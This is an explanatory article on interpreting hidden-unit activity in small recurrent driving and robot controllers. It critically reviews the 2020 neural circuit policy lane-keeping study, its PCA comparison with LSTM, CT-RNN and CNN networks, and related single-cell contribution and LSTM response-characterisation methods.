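# Interpreting hidden-unit dynamics in small recurrent neural controllers

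## Recurrent controllers, hidden units and principal components

A recurrent neural controller is an artificial neural network that turns observations into control commands and keeps an internal state between time steps. Engineers train such networks to steer cars, park robots and move simulated bodies. The internal state is a list of numbers, each the activity of one hidden unit, also called a neuron or a cell. Anyone with access to the network can log these numbers while the controller runs. Explaining how they relate to the control commands is much harder, and it matters for safety when the controller drives a car on a real road.

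### The state update and the readout

Take a car that has to stay in its lane. A camera delivers 30 frames a second, and a stack of image filters reduces each frame to a short list of features. In the driving network that Hasani (2020), in *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, a doctoral thesis at TU Wien, describes, the list has 32 entries. This list is the observation, o(t). The recurrent controller combines it with the hidden state h(t) and issues an output y(t), here a steering command. Two equations cover the whole process:

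h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t))

y(t) = g(h(t))

The first equation is the state update and the second is the readout. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of neural computation, uses the same pair with different symbols for all discrete-time recurrent models. It defines a state as the set of variables that, together with the current input, determines what happens next without the full past. Training sets the weights inside f and g, which then stay fixed, so if the car steers differently on two identical frames, the hidden state must have differed.

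The practical reason for having a hidden state h(t) is that it can carry information forward from earlier frames, which a recurrent network can use to damp a disturbance such as a moment of glare. A network without a state steers by the latest frame alone, so the glare directly affects its steering command.

In the equations above, a frame affects the output one step, or a thirtieth of a second, later. Hasani's thesis numbers the steps so that the current frame affects the current output. The numbering doesn't change the network's behaviour, but an analyst who aligns hidden activity with steering has to know which convention the log uses.

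In many networks the readout is a weighted sum, y(t) = w₁h₁(t) + … + w_N h_N(t) + b, where N is the number of hidden units. The weights w₁ to w_N define one direction in the N-dimensional space of hidden states, and only movement along that direction changes the output at that instant. Movement at right angles to it leaves the current steering command unchanged but can still affect later commands through the state update. Neuroscientists have found the same arrangement in animals. In *Embodied sensorimotor control*, a review of how brains control movement, Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) report that activity in motor cortex while an animal prepares to move lies nearly at right angles to its activity during the movement, which helps explain why preparing a reach does not move the arm.

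Some designs have no separate readout because the output is itself one of the recurrent neurons, and g only selects that neuron's activity, perhaps rescaling it. The last layer of Hasani's driving network, for example, is a single "motor neuron" with its own state and time constant. The theory of such networks has treated outputs this way from the start. *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018) counts the output units as part of the network alongside the hidden ones. A recording of "all neurons" from such a network therefore already contains the output, so any later claim that the neurons predict the output is partly circular.

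### Four kinds of recurrent unit

The state update f can take many forms, and four of them recur in the research on small controllers.

**Plain recurrent network.** Each unit adds up the weighted activity of all units at the previous step and the weighted observations, then squashes the sum through a nonlinear function:

h(t) = tanh(W_h h(t−1) + W_o o(t) + b)

If the function is tanh, every activity lies between −1 and 1. These networks are hard to train on long sequences because the error signal tends to shrink toward zero or grow very large as training sends it back through the time steps.

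**LSTM.** The long short-term memory network was the remedy. Each unit has a memory cell c(t) next to its visible activity h(t), and gates with values between 0 and 1 control what enters the cell, what stays in it and what leaves:

c(t) = forget gate × c(t−1) + input gate × new candidate value

h(t) = output gate × tanh(c(t))

With the forget gate near 1 and the input gate near 0, an LSTM cell holds its value over many steps. Anyone studying an LSTM must therefore decide whether "the activity of a unit" means the cell state c or the hidden state h. The two can look quite different, since h stays between −1 and 1 while c is unbounded. Hasani clipped the LSTM's states to the range from −5 to 5 for the driving tests because he was concerned that they would grow without limit on a drive much longer than the training clips, which lasted about half a second. He also doubts that long memory suits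 the task. He argues that people following a lane do not consult what the road looked like more than a few seconds ago, and that an LSTM may pick up chance long-range patterns in its training data.

**Continuous-time network.** Here a differential equation replaces the step-by-step rule. For unit i,

dh_i/dt = −h_i/τ_i + (weighted and squashed input)

The first term is a leak that makes activity decay towards zero when input stops, and the time constant τ_i sets the rate. After 0.3 seconds, a unit with a time constant of 0.1 seconds retains 5% of its activity, while one with a time constant of 1 second retains 74%. Fast units can therefore follow jitter in the road, and slow ones average over a bend. On a computer, a numerical solver advances the equation in small steps (Hasani ran six per camera frame), so the network again has the form h(t+1) = f(h(t), o(t)).

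**Liquid time-constant neuron.** In an ordinary continuous-time network the time constants no longer change once training is over. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, made them depend on the input. Write s(t) for the drive that a unit receives from the observations and from other units. Then

dh/dt = −(1/τ + s)·h + s·A

where A is a constant that training sets. The drive appears twice. It pulls the activity towards A, and it adds to the leak, so that the unit's effective time constant becomes

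τ_eff = τ / (1 + τ·s)

With τ at 1 second and no drive, the unit relaxes towards zero with a time constant of 1 second. A steady drive of 4 per second makes it settle at 0.8·A with a time constant of 0.2 seconds. Hasani and colleagues proved that the effective time constant stays between τ and a lower bound that depends on the unit's incoming connections. They also proved that the activity stays within fixed limits however large the input grows, so these units need no clipping. An analyst can therefore record both a liquid neuron's activity and its time constant at each moment.

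"Liquid" refers to the type of unit in a network, not the network's size. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists a family of liquid-inspired models with up to 8.3 billion parameters. A small liquid network and a large LSTM therefore differ in the type of unit as well as the number of units, which matters when comparing them.

### Principal component analysis

A controller with 64 hidden units produces 64 curves over time, too many to take in at once. The curves often resemble one another because the units are connected and respond to the same road. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses this resemblance to find the directions in hidden-state space along which the activity varies most, ordered by the amount of variation. The procedure has six steps.

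1. Record the activity of the N hidden units over T time steps in a table with T rows and N columns. One minute of driving at 30 steps a second gives 1,800 rows.
2. Centre the table: subtract from each column its own average over time. Call the result X, and its row at time t x(t).
3. Form the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / (T − 1). It has N rows and N columns. The diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and every other entry measures how far two units rise and fall together.
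4. Find the eigenvectors v_k and eigenvalues λ_k of C, which satisfy C·v_k = λ_k·v_k. Scale each eigenvector to length 1 and sort them by eigenvalue, largest first. Each eigenvector is a principal component: a list of N weights, one per unit. Its eigenvalue is the variance of the activity along that direction.
5. Compute the scores z_k(t) = v_k · x(t). The score is a single curve that tracks how far the hidden state lies along component k at time t.
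6. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them. The quotient λ_k / (λ₁ + … + λ_N) is the variance explained by component k.

Suppose a controller has two hidden units with variances 5 and 2 and covariance 2. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 6 and 1. The first principal component weights the units 0.89 and 0.45 and explains 6/7 of the variance, or 86%. The second weights them 0.45 and −0.89 and explains the other 14%.

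If the readout computes the steering command as 2h₁ + h₂, the command depends only on the first component. With a readout of h₁ − 2h₂, it depends only on the second, and the component with 86% of the variance has no effect on the command at that moment. The hidden activity and its PCA are identical in both cases, so connecting variance explained with what the controller does requires further evidence.

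Many analysts standardise the units first by dividing each centred column by its standard deviation, so that every unit has variance 1. In the example, the first component then weights both units equally, at 0.71, and its share of the variance falls from 86% to 82%. The effect can be much larger. If the activity of unit 1 is multiplied by ten, the correlation between the units doesn't change, but the unstandardised first component now explains more than 99% of the variance and consists almost entirely of unit 1. The standardised share stays at 82%. Standardising therefore keeps a unit from dominating just because its scale is larger, as an LSTM cell that ranges up to 5 might dominate one that stays near zero. However, it also makes a unit that barely moves count as much as the most active one, even if those small movements are noise. Neither option is right in general, but percentages from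 standardised and raw data are not comparable.

Three more properties limit what one can conclude from a PCA plot. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so a score that rises on left turns in one network and falls on them in another does not by itself indicate a difference between the networks. PCA also ignores time order, so shuffling the 1,800 rows leaves the components unchanged. It can therefore show where the hidden state goes, but not the rule that moves it. To study that rule, researchers look for features such as fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged. Finally, each component is a straight line, so PCA needs two components to capture a hidden state that moves around a circle, even though a single angle describes its position.

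The result also depends on the drive. A lane-keeping controller steers little on a straight road, and a recording from such a road may yield one dominant component for that reason alone.

### Replay and driving

An analyst can record a controller's activity in two ways. In open-loop replay, the analyst feeds the controller a stored sequence of camera frames, often from a human driver, and logs the hidden units and the output, but the output does not steer the car. In closed-loop driving, the output turns the wheels, the car moves, and the next frame shows the road from the car's new position.

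Suppose the controller steers slightly too far left. In replay, the next frame still shows the human driver's well-centred view, so the mistake adds only a small error on one frame. On the road, the car drifts and the next frame shows the lane from an unfamiliar position. The controller may then correct the drift or make it worse, so errors can build up. Hasani notes that ordinary supervised training ignores this feedback, and reports that networks with excellent scores on recorded sequences sometimes failed to steer the car safely. For example, in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020), the journal article that grew out of the thesis, the LSTM did best on recorded data but drove poorly once the researchers disturbed its input.

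The closed loop also complicates interpretation. If a hidden unit's activation rises whenever the car steers left, the unit may be driving the steering, or it may be responding to the view of the road, which changes as the car turns. Both can be true at once, and a correlation between the unit and the output cannot separate the two effects.

Replay remains useful here because an analyst can store the frames from a closed-loop drive and run them through the network again. Given the same starting state and frames, the unaltered network reproduces the hidden activity of the original drive. If the analyst silences a unit during the replay, the steering output changes, but the later frames still come from the original drive, which the altered controller might never have completed.

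Researchers can use these tools to test whether single hidden units or the largest principal components track a recurrent controller's steering command, and whether either relationship still holds under intervention. They can also ask whether a small network is easier to interpret. A person can look through the activity curves of all 19 neurons in the 2020 lane-keeping network in a few minutes, but can't do the same with thousands. However, a small network may have to use each unit for several purposes at once, so its units may still be hard to interpret.

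## The 2020 lane-keeping study that compared 19 neurons with larger networks

In 2020 researchers from TU Wien, the Institute of Science and Technology Austria (ISTA) and MIT had four neural networks steer the same car and compared the activity inside them. The work formed part of Hasani's thesis, and he, Lechner and four colleagues published it later that year as *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*. The researchers concluded that the smallest network, which had 19 neurons, had more compact hidden activity than the larger networks, and that a person could work out what each of its neurons did.

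### The four networks

The 19-neuron network is a neural circuit policy (NCP), a sparsely wired controller made of liquid time-constant neurons. Its layout loosely follows the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The 32 image features feed 12 interneurons, which feed 6 command neurons, which feed a single motor neuron. The design procedure Hasani describes draws these connections at random. Each connection is equally likely to excite or inhibit its target, and any neuron left without input then receives about the average number of connections that the others in its layer have. The finished network has 253 connections.

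Only the command neurons connect to one another, and the interneurons receive no connections from the command or motor neurons. An interneuron that becomes active on left turns must therefore be responding to the image features, because the steering command can affect it only by moving the car, which changes the next camera frame.

Two of the larger networks, an LSTM and a continuous-time network (CT-RNN), were also recurrent, with 64 units each. Both had the same arrangement of image filters as the NCP, but the filters were trained separately for each network, so the three controllers received different sets of 32 features. The fourth network was a convolutional neural network (CNN) with no hidden state, so its activity at any point in a drive depended only on the current frame. Its image filters fed a layer of 1,000 units, then a layer of 100, then the output.

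"Small" describes only the NCP's controller, which has 1,065 trainable parameters, compared with 6,273 for the CT-RNN and 24,897 for the LSTM. The image filters in front of each controller add another 79,420, so the full NCP system is only 6% smaller than the CT-RNN system, though it is 63 times smaller than the CNN.

The networks differ more in their wiring. The LSTM has 24,640 connections and the CT-RNN has 6,112, about 97 and 24 times as many as the NCP. Yuan (2020), covering the study for the technology site Synced, gave the ratios as 970 and 241, which are ten times too high by the thesis's counts.

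### Training and the test drives

The networks learned from about 94 minutes of human driving on a private test track, a quarter of which the researchers set aside for validation. The track's roads were narrower than public ones and had no lane markings. The training target was the curvature of the path that the human driver took:

y = γ / v

Here γ is the rate at which the car turns, in radians per second, and v is its speed in metres per second. A car that turns at 0.2 radians per second while moving at 4.47 metres per second follows a curvature of 0.045 per metre, which corresponds to a circle with a radius of 22 metres. A second formula converts the network's output into a steering-wheel angle:

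α = K · arctan(L · y)

K is the car's steering ratio and L is its length. Since the angle rises steadily with the curvature, plotting hidden activity against either one gives the same order from right to left turns.

Training minimised the squared error, with extra weight on curves because straight road dominated the recordings. Hasani used a learning rate of 0.0005 for the CNN, the LSTM and the CT-RNN. For the NCP he used 0.001 in the controller and 0.000025 in the image filters, a twentieth of the rate used for the other networks. He tuned these values informally, without an exhaustive search. The length of training also differed, from 12 passes through the data for the LSTM and the CNN to 55 for the NCP.

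Each network steered a Toyota Prius around the outer loop of the track at a constant 4.47 metres per second (16 kilometres per hour). It drove five laps with clean images and further laps with random noise added to the images. Whenever the car left the road, a person steered it back and counted a crash. The NCP performed best as the noise increased.

The researchers then fed the recorded frames from these drives back through the networks to recover the hidden activity. All the laps ran counterclockwise, so the recordings contain more turning to the left than to the right.

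### Cells and components plotted against steering

One figure in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* compares the NCP with the LSTM in three displays. The first has a separate plot for each cell, with the network's output on the horizontal axis and the cell's activity on the vertical axis. Each point is coloured by steering angle, from yellow for sharp left turns to blue for sharp right turns. A thin, steady curve means that the cell's activity and the output move together, but does not show which depends on the other. The colour adds little because the steering angle largely repeats the horizontal axis.

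The second display shows PCA on the cells and the output together, and the third shows PCA on the cells alone. Colour is more useful in these two because a reader can check whether left and right turns fall in different regions. Comparing the two displays also shows roughly how much the output shapes the components. The output can influence the components more in the NCP, where it is one of 14 variables, than in the LSTM, where it is one of 65.

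The figure covers all 64 LSTM cells but only 13 of the 19 NCP cells, and the researchers do not identify the 13 in the caption. They could be the 12 interneurons and the motor neuron, though other selections would also add up to 13. If so, one of the 13 plots shows the output against itself, and the PCA on "cells only" includes the output. The figure would also leave out the six command neurons, the only ones with connections among themselves. The researchers have put the data from the test drives online, so someone could settle the question by recomputing the figure.

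### The first component's share of the variance

For the main comparison, Hasani ran PCA on the activity of the neurons in each of the four networks during the test drives, leaving out the steering command to see how well the neurons alone reflected the driving. The last column of the table gives the share of the variance that the first component explains.

| Network | Units | Trainable parameters, filters included | Passes through the training data | Variance explained by first component |
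|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 19 | 80,485 | 55 | 92% |
| CNN | 1,100 | 5,068,900 | 12 | 83% |
| CT-RNN | 64 | 85,693 | 34 | 60% |
| LSTM | 64 | 104,317 | 12 | 51% |

By this measure, the NCP's activity is nearly one-dimensional, because a single curve over time captures most of what its neurons do. The other networks need two or three components to reach 90%.

In the PCA, one component explains 92% of the variance in hidden activity. Hasani writes that it explains 92% of the entire driving profile, but PCA does not measure that. Testing how much of the driving the component explains would require predicting the steering from its score and reporting the error.

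As a visual check, he coloured each network's route on a map by the score of the first component, and then by the score of the second. On the NCP's maps, the first component takes different values on curves and on straight road, while the second follows finer corrections. In his reading, no other network's first component separates curves from straights in this way. The maps are better evidence than the percentages because they connect the component to what the car was doing, but he judged them by eye and gives no figure for how well the scores match the steering.

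It is also unclear whether this analysis counts the motor neuron among the NCP's neurons. If it does, leaving out the steering command changed nothing. If every unit had the same variance, the motor neuron would contribute about 5% of the total (one neuron in 19), too little to explain the gap between 92% and 60%. Including it would still make the match between the first component and the road look somewhat better than it is.

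### Whether size explains the ranking

The ranking of the four networks does not follow their size. The CNN has by far the most units but comes second, and the LSTM and the CT-RNN differ by nine percentage points although each has 64 units. Excluding the CNN is reasonable because it is not recurrent, but that leaves one network with 19 units and two with 64, and the smaller one also differs from the others in neuron type, wiring and training.

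Hasani could have separated some of these factors, because he trained LSTMs and CT-RNNs with 19 units and two variants of the NCP, one with random wiring and one with full connections. However, he tested them only on recorded driving from public roads and reported only their errors. The mean squared error was 3.22 for the standard NCP, 3.38 for the 19-unit LSTM and 3.62 for the 19-unit CT-RNN. Both NCP variants did much worse, at about 5.2, which suggests that wiring matters for accuracy even when the number and type of neurons stay the same. But the errors varied so much between the ten test sets, with standard deviations of about 4 to 5, that none of these differences is reliable. PCA on the 19-unit LSTM would have been more informative about size. Size would be a plausible cause if the first component also explained around 90% of the variance, while a figure closer to 50% would make the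 neuron type or the wiring more likely.

The first component can also explain more of the variance in a small network simply because there are fewer units. Suppose that all units vary independently, and that one has a variance of 100 while each of the others has a variance of 1. With 19 units, the first component explains 100/118 of the variance, or 85%. With 64 units, it explains 100/163, or 61%. The two networks differ only in their number of minor units. Standardising the units would remove this effect, but Hasani does not mention doing so. There is no evidence that one neuron dominated the NCP like this. The example shows only that a gap of the reported size can arise without any difference in how the networks represent the road.

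The type of neuron may matter too. Hasani measured the largest jump in each neuron's activity from one time step to the next and found that the NCP's neurons changed most smoothly. Slow neurons follow the broad shape of the road but not fast detail, so their curves tend to look alike, which raises the first component's share. A large network of slow neurons might therefore score as high as the NCP.

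Finally, the comparison seems to rest on one trained network of each kind. The five recordings behind each PCA result match each network's five clean laps, so they would capture variation between laps but not between training runs. A second NCP with newly drawn wiring and new starting weights might score well below 92%, or a second CT-RNN well above 60%.

### Activity and coupling sensitivity of single cells

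The researchers also tried to interpret the NCP one neuron at a time. They recorded each neuron's activity and what they call its coupling sensitivity, and plotted both on the map of the route. Coupling sensitivity describes how fast a neuron reacts. The maps show it as the neuron's time constant, so a high value means the neuron reacts slowly.

In the model that Hasani and colleagues use, a liquid neuron's time constant shortens whenever an incoming connection opens, whichever way that connection pulls the neuron's activity. For example, a neuron might have a time constant of 1 second at rest and two incoming connections, each of which adds a drive of 2 per second when fully open. One pulls the activity towards +1 and the other towards −1. The activity rests at 0 when both connections are closed, and it is still 0 when both are fully open because the two pulls cancel, but the time constant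 drops to 1/(1 + 2 + 2), or 0.2 seconds. The time constant therefore shows strong, conflicting input that the activity does not, though neither quantity shows how the neuron affects the steering.

Hasani describes five of the 19 neurons in words:

- The motor neuron's activity follows the main driving situations. It reacts more slowly in turns, which he interprets as caution, and at a fairly constant speed on straight road.
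- Interneuron 1 becomes active on left turns and also reacts faster there.
- Interneuron 2 becomes active on right turns.
- Command neuron 1 stays active on straight road and switches off on left turns.
- Command neuron 2 has low activity overall and responds to small irregularities while the car drives straight.

He provides the same two maps for the other neurons without a description. A map can also make a neuron look more specialised than it is. Each stretch of the track has its own curvature, trees, shadows and road edges, so a neuron that responds to a patch of shade could look like a left-turn neuron if the shade falls on a left-hand bend. Driving the loop clockwise would be a simple test, since the left-hand bends would become right-hand ones.

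An LSTM's forget gate provides a measure similar to coupling sensitivity. At 30 frames a second, a gate value of 0.9 corresponds to a time constant of about 0.3 seconds. The researchers could have mapped the forget gates of the 64 LSTM cells the same way, but Hasani presents cell-by-cell maps only for the NCP. Readers therefore cannot tell how much easier the NCP's neurons are to interpret than LSTM cells given the same analysis.

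### The claim that every cell has an identifiable role

In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani concluded from these maps that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified", and that this is impossible in larger deep learning models. In *New deep learning models*, an announcement by Lechner's institute, ISTA, the researchers presented networks built on these biological principles as an alternative to black-box systems.

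The maps support the weaker claim that a person can see when each neuron is active, but they don't establish what role it plays. Showing that interneuron 1 makes the car turn left would require silencing it and checking whether left turns get worse, and Hasani's results for the driving network include no such ablation. Interneuron 1 may contribute to left turns, or it may respond to left-hand bends but have little effect on the command neurons.

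The claim about larger models is hard to reconcile with the next chapter of the thesis, where Hasani presents a method for ranking the individual cells of trained LSTMs by importance, checks the ranking by ablation, and reports that the method scales to networks with millions of parameters. Inspecting every cell of a large network by hand would take too much time, but automated methods can partly overcome that limit.

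The 19 neurons are also only the last stage of the system. Nearly 99% of its trainable parameters are in the image filters, so a complete account of the neurons would still not explain how the system finds the road in an image. To study the filters, the researchers used saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image a network uses. The maps highlighted the horizon of the road for the NCP's filters and the roadsides for those of the LSTM and the CNN. But the method computes each map from the activity of the image filters alone, without the 19 neurons or the steering command, so the map can't show which parts of the image the controller used.

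*Exploring Latent Pathways* (2024) cites experiments in which some popular saliency methods picked out regions that reflected the dataset rather than the model's reasoning. It therefore combines an NCP with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a short list of numbers, so that a person can examine the controller's inputs more directly.

### Later work

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the PCA comparison, or a version that varies the number of units while keeping the neuron type, wiring and training fixed. Researchers have applied the NCP to new tasks or compared liquid networks in other ways. For example, Tylkin, Wang and colleagues used compact NCPs for autonomous flight. Amini and Rus worked on both that study and the driving study, so a similar finding in the flight study would not be fully independent.

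*Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization* (2025) compares liquid networks with conventional recurrent ones on those three qualities, but not on interpretability. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) reports that hidden states settle into repeating cycles in both conventional recurrent networks and newer state-space models. If the 2020 controllers behaved the same way, a high share for the first component would describe them incompletely, because a cycle needs at least two components.

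## Relating a single hidden unit to the output

The simplest way to relate a hidden unit to a controller's output is to plot one point per time step, with the output on the horizontal axis and the unit's activity on the vertical axis. The 2020 lane-keeping study includes such plots for 64 LSTM cells and 13 NCP cells.

### Shapes in the plot

Most of these plots show one of five shapes, or a mixture of them.

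- A thin rising or falling curve lets an analyst read the steering off the unit. The curve often flattens at its ends because a tanh unit cannot go beyond −1 or 1. In those flat stretches the steering can still change while the unit barely moves.
- A one-sided response stays near one value for right turns and rises with the sharpness of left turns, or the reverse. The unit separates gentle left turns from sharp ones but treats all right turns alike. Two such units facing opposite ways can cover the whole range.
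- A flat line means that the unit hardly moves while the output does. The unit may be useless, or it may respond to something that never happened in the recording, such as glare.
- In a loop, the same output occurs with two different activities, one as the car steers into a bend and the other as it straightens out. The usual cause is a delay.
- A cloud means that the output alone tells an analyst little about the activity. The two may be unrelated, or the unit may depend on several things at once, of which the output is one.

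### A unit that follows the output with a delay

Suppose a car weaves gently with a period of 4 seconds, so its steering output is y(t) = sin(2πt/4), with t in seconds. One hidden unit repeats the output half a second later, so its activity is h(t) = y(t − 0.5). The output half a second ago therefore determines the unit's current activity exactly.

The plot still isn't a line. When the output passes through zero on its way up, the unit is at −0.71, and when the output passes through zero on its way down, the unit is at +0.71. The points trace a tilted ellipse:

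y² + h² − 1.41·y·h = 0.5

The correlation between the two signals equals the cosine of the phase lag. A delay of half a second is an eighth of the period, or 45 degrees, so the correlation is 0.71. With a delay of one second, the ellipse becomes a circle and the correlation falls to zero. With a delay of two seconds, the points lie on a line with negative slope and the correlation is −1.

Joining the points in time order recovers some of the lost timing. In this example they run counterclockwise because the unit lags the output, and they would run clockwise if it led by half a second. But a unit that led the output by 1.5 seconds with its sign reversed would trace the same ellipse in the same direction. An analyst needs data from a less regular road to tell the two apart.

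The correlation also depends on how long the bends in the road take. If they take 20 seconds instead of 4, the same half-second delay gives a correlation of 0.99.

Delays like this are common in recurrent controllers. A continuous-time unit with a time constant of 0.64 seconds lags its input by half a second on the 4-second weave, so it trails the output if the output follows the same input immediately. In closed-loop driving, a unit can also trail the output because steering changes the view to which the unit responds.

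### Correlation, lagged correlation and R-squared

With dozens of units, analysts usually summarise each plot with a number. The correlation r is

r = Σ (h(t) − h̄)(y(t) − ȳ) / √( Σ (h(t) − h̄)² · Σ (y(t) − ȳ)² )

where h̄ and ȳ are averages over the recording. It runs from −1 to 1. The lagged correlation r(k) is the same quantity computed between h(t + k) and y(t), and analysts look for the lag k at which it is largest. R-squared measures how well a fitted model predicts the output from the unit. If ŷ(t) is the prediction, then

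R² = 1 − Σ (y(t) − ŷ(t))² / Σ (y(t) − ȳ)²

For a straight-line fit on a single unit, R² is the square of r.

The table applies these measures to four made-up units on the 4-second weave, recorded at 30 steps a second.

| Activity of the unit | Shape of the plot | Correlation | Best lagged correlation | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output 15 steps earlier | Loop | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
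| The output on left turns, zero on right turns | One-sided | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| The square of the output | U-shape | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The output plus an unrelated signal of equal variance | Cloud | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The one-sided unit has the highest plain correlation even though it carries no information about how sharp a right turn is. The squared unit scores zero on every measure, yet it tracks exactly how hard the car is turning, in either direction. A quadratic curve would predict this unit perfectly from the output, but no curve could predict the output from the unit, because each activity level is equally likely on left and right turns. An R² therefore means little unless the analyst states the type of curve and the direction of the prediction.

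Lagged correlation detects the delayed unit's relation to the output and distinguishes it from the noisy unit, which has the same plain correlation. But it only handles a fixed delay, and a liquid neuron's delay changes with its input. On a regular weave, the correlation also peaks again every 120 steps. Searching many units at many lags will produce some high values by chance, especially since steering changes slowly. One minute of this weave gives 1,800 rows but only 15 repetitions of the same movement, so a test that treats the rows as independent will greatly overstate significance.

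None of these numbers reflects scale. A unit whose activity varies by only a thousandth can correlate perfectly with the output and have almost no effect on it if its outgoing weights are small. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) uses two terms from neuroscience to explain why correlation and effect can differ. A unit's receptive field is how it turns inputs into activity, and its projective field is how it influences later processing. Activity reflects only the receptive field, so an analyst has to determine the unit's influence separately, by ablation or by computing its contribution to the output.

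### The contribution measure in the worm-circuit controllers

Work on an earlier family of worm-inspired controllers included one attempt to replace reading plots with a count. In *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018) trained the tap-withdrawal circuit of *C. elegans*, which makes the worm move forwards or backwards in response to a tap on its dish, to control robots. The controller keeps the circuit's wiring, with 11 neurons and 28 connections, and training adjusts only their parameters. By contrast, the 2020 lane-keeping network borrows only the worm's layered layout.

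One task was to park a rover by driving it along a fixed route: forward, left, forward, right, forward, stop. The researchers trained the circuit in a simulator by random search, which changes the parameters at random and keeps the changes that improve the score. The score depended on how close the rover was to each checkpoint at a set deadline. They then ran the trained circuit on a real robot.

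Of the four sensory neurons, PVD receives the rover's x position, PLM its y position, AVM the start signal and ALM the orientation. Five neurons connect the sensors to the motor neurons, and two of these are command neurons. AVA drives right turns and forward motion, and AVB drives left turns and forward motion. The motor neuron RGT turns the rover to the right.

In *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (2018), Hasani, Lechner and colleagues defined a four-step measure of how each neuron contributes to a motor neuron such as RGT.

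1. Plot the activity of the neuron against the activity of the motor neuron.
2. Compute the slope s of the line between each point and the next one in time.
3. Convert each slope to an angle, arctan(s), which lies between −π/2 and π/2. The set of all these angles is Ω.
4. Draw a histogram of Ω and compare the number of positive angles with the number of negative ones.

An angle is positive when the hidden neuron and the motor neuron both rose or both fell during that step, and negative when they moved in opposite directions. Angles near zero or ±π/2 come from steps when one neuron moved much more than the other. A hidden neuron is a positive contributor if its angles are mostly positive and a negative or "antagonistic" one if they are mostly negative. Otherwise it contributes in phases, sometimes moving with the motor neuron and sometimes against it.

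The published thresholds don't separate neurons into positive, negative and phase-changing classes. A neuron counts as positive if it has more than half as many positive angles as negative ones, and as negative if it has more than half as many negative angles as positive ones. A neuron with 600 positive and 400 negative angles meets both conditions, and only a neuron with no positive or negative angles fails both. *A Natural Lottery Ticket Winner* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2020) repeats these thresholds. The intended rule probably required one sign to outnumber the other by two to one, which would make the 600–400 neuron phase-changing.

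The two-to-one rule tolerates short delays. The unit that trails the 4-second weave by half a second moves in the same direction as the output in 75% of steps, so it counts as positive. With a delay of more than two thirds of a second, the share falls below two thirds and the unit counts as phase-changing, even though its relation to the output is still exact.

The count also gives every step the same weight, however small the movement. Suppose a recording has 200 steps of turning, in which two neurons move together, and 800 steps of straight driving, in which both jitter at random. About 600 angles will be positive and 400 negative, and the rule will fail to detect the strong relation during the turn.

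For RGT, Hasani and colleagues classed AVM, AVD and AVA as positive contributors; PVD, PLM and PVC as antagonistic ones; and DVA and AVB as phase-changing. The label for AVA is plausible because AVA connects directly to the motor neuron for right turns. The results for AVD and PVC also fit what Lechner and colleagues saw in their parking circuit. There, AVD was more active in right turns than in left ones, and PVC passed signals to AVB, the command neuron for left turns.

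The sensory neurons are harder to accept as contributors. PVD's activity is a rescaled copy of the x position, and no other neuron feeds into it. Its antagonistic label therefore means that, over most of the run, the rover's x position rose while RGT's activity fell, or the reverse. On a fixed route with a single right turn, the shape of the route alone could explain this. A mirrored route would be a useful check, like driving the lane-keeping loop clockwise. Silencing PVD would show whether the right turn depends on it.

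### Test signals for isolated LSTM cells

Plots and counts depend on what happened during the recording. To understand an unfamiliar electronic circuit, an engineer would instead feed it standard signals and measure the response. Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to single LSTM cells in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*.

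They take one cell out of a trained network, together with its own input and recurrent weights, and treat it as a small system of its own. They feed it a step, which jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through the sequence, and a sinusoid. Five measurements describe the response:

- the delta response, which is the final output after the step minus the initial output;
- the settling time, from the step until the output comes within a 90% window of its final value;
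- the amplitude of the response to the sinusoid;
- the main frequency of that response;
- the correlation between the sinusoid and the response, as a measure of how well their phases align.

The researchers expected cells with a large delta response or a large amplitude to matter most to the network's output. The settling time separates fast cells from slow ones.

The phase measurement is the weakest of the five. It adds up the products of the two centred signals without dividing by their magnitudes, so a strong response that is badly out of phase can score as high as a weak one that is perfectly in phase. The researchers also call cells phase-shifting when they respond at a different frequency from the input, but a phase shift does not change a sinusoid's frequency.

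In a 64-cell network that classified handwritten digits from a sequence of 784 pixels, the researchers used settling times to identify about 20 fast cells and 10 slow ones. When they showed the intact network a digit 6, the fast cells reacted almost immediately and the slow cells later. The behavior of the isolated cells therefore carried over to the working network, at least in speed.

To test whether the measurements predict a cell's importance, the researchers trained four networks of 128 cells each. One classified handwritten digits, one classified protein structure, and the other two forecast stock prices and atmospheric CO₂. The researchers then silenced the cells one at a time and recorded how much the error changed.

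In the digit and CO₂ networks, silencing cells with a large amplitude or a large delta response, whether positive or negative, did the most damage. In the stock network, most cells responded weakly, and the few that responded most strongly mattered more. In the protein network, silencing any cell had about the same effect, and the researchers report that the measurements had predicted this.

The published averages make the protein result look less like a success. The spread in amplitude across cells is 0.22 in the protein network and 0.04 in the CO₂ network, and the delta response also varies much more in the protein network. By these figures, ablation should have shown larger differences between cells in the protein network, but it found none there. The paper also describes the protein cells as the fastest of the four networks, although its table lists them with the longest average settling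 time.

The comparison is only visual. The researchers sorted the cells by each measurement and smoothed the ablation effects with a moving average over 23 cells, nearly a fifth of the network. The smoothed curves can show that groups of strongly responding cells tend to matter more, but not that the method identifies the most important cell. A rank correlation between predicted and measured importance would have shown how good the predictions are.

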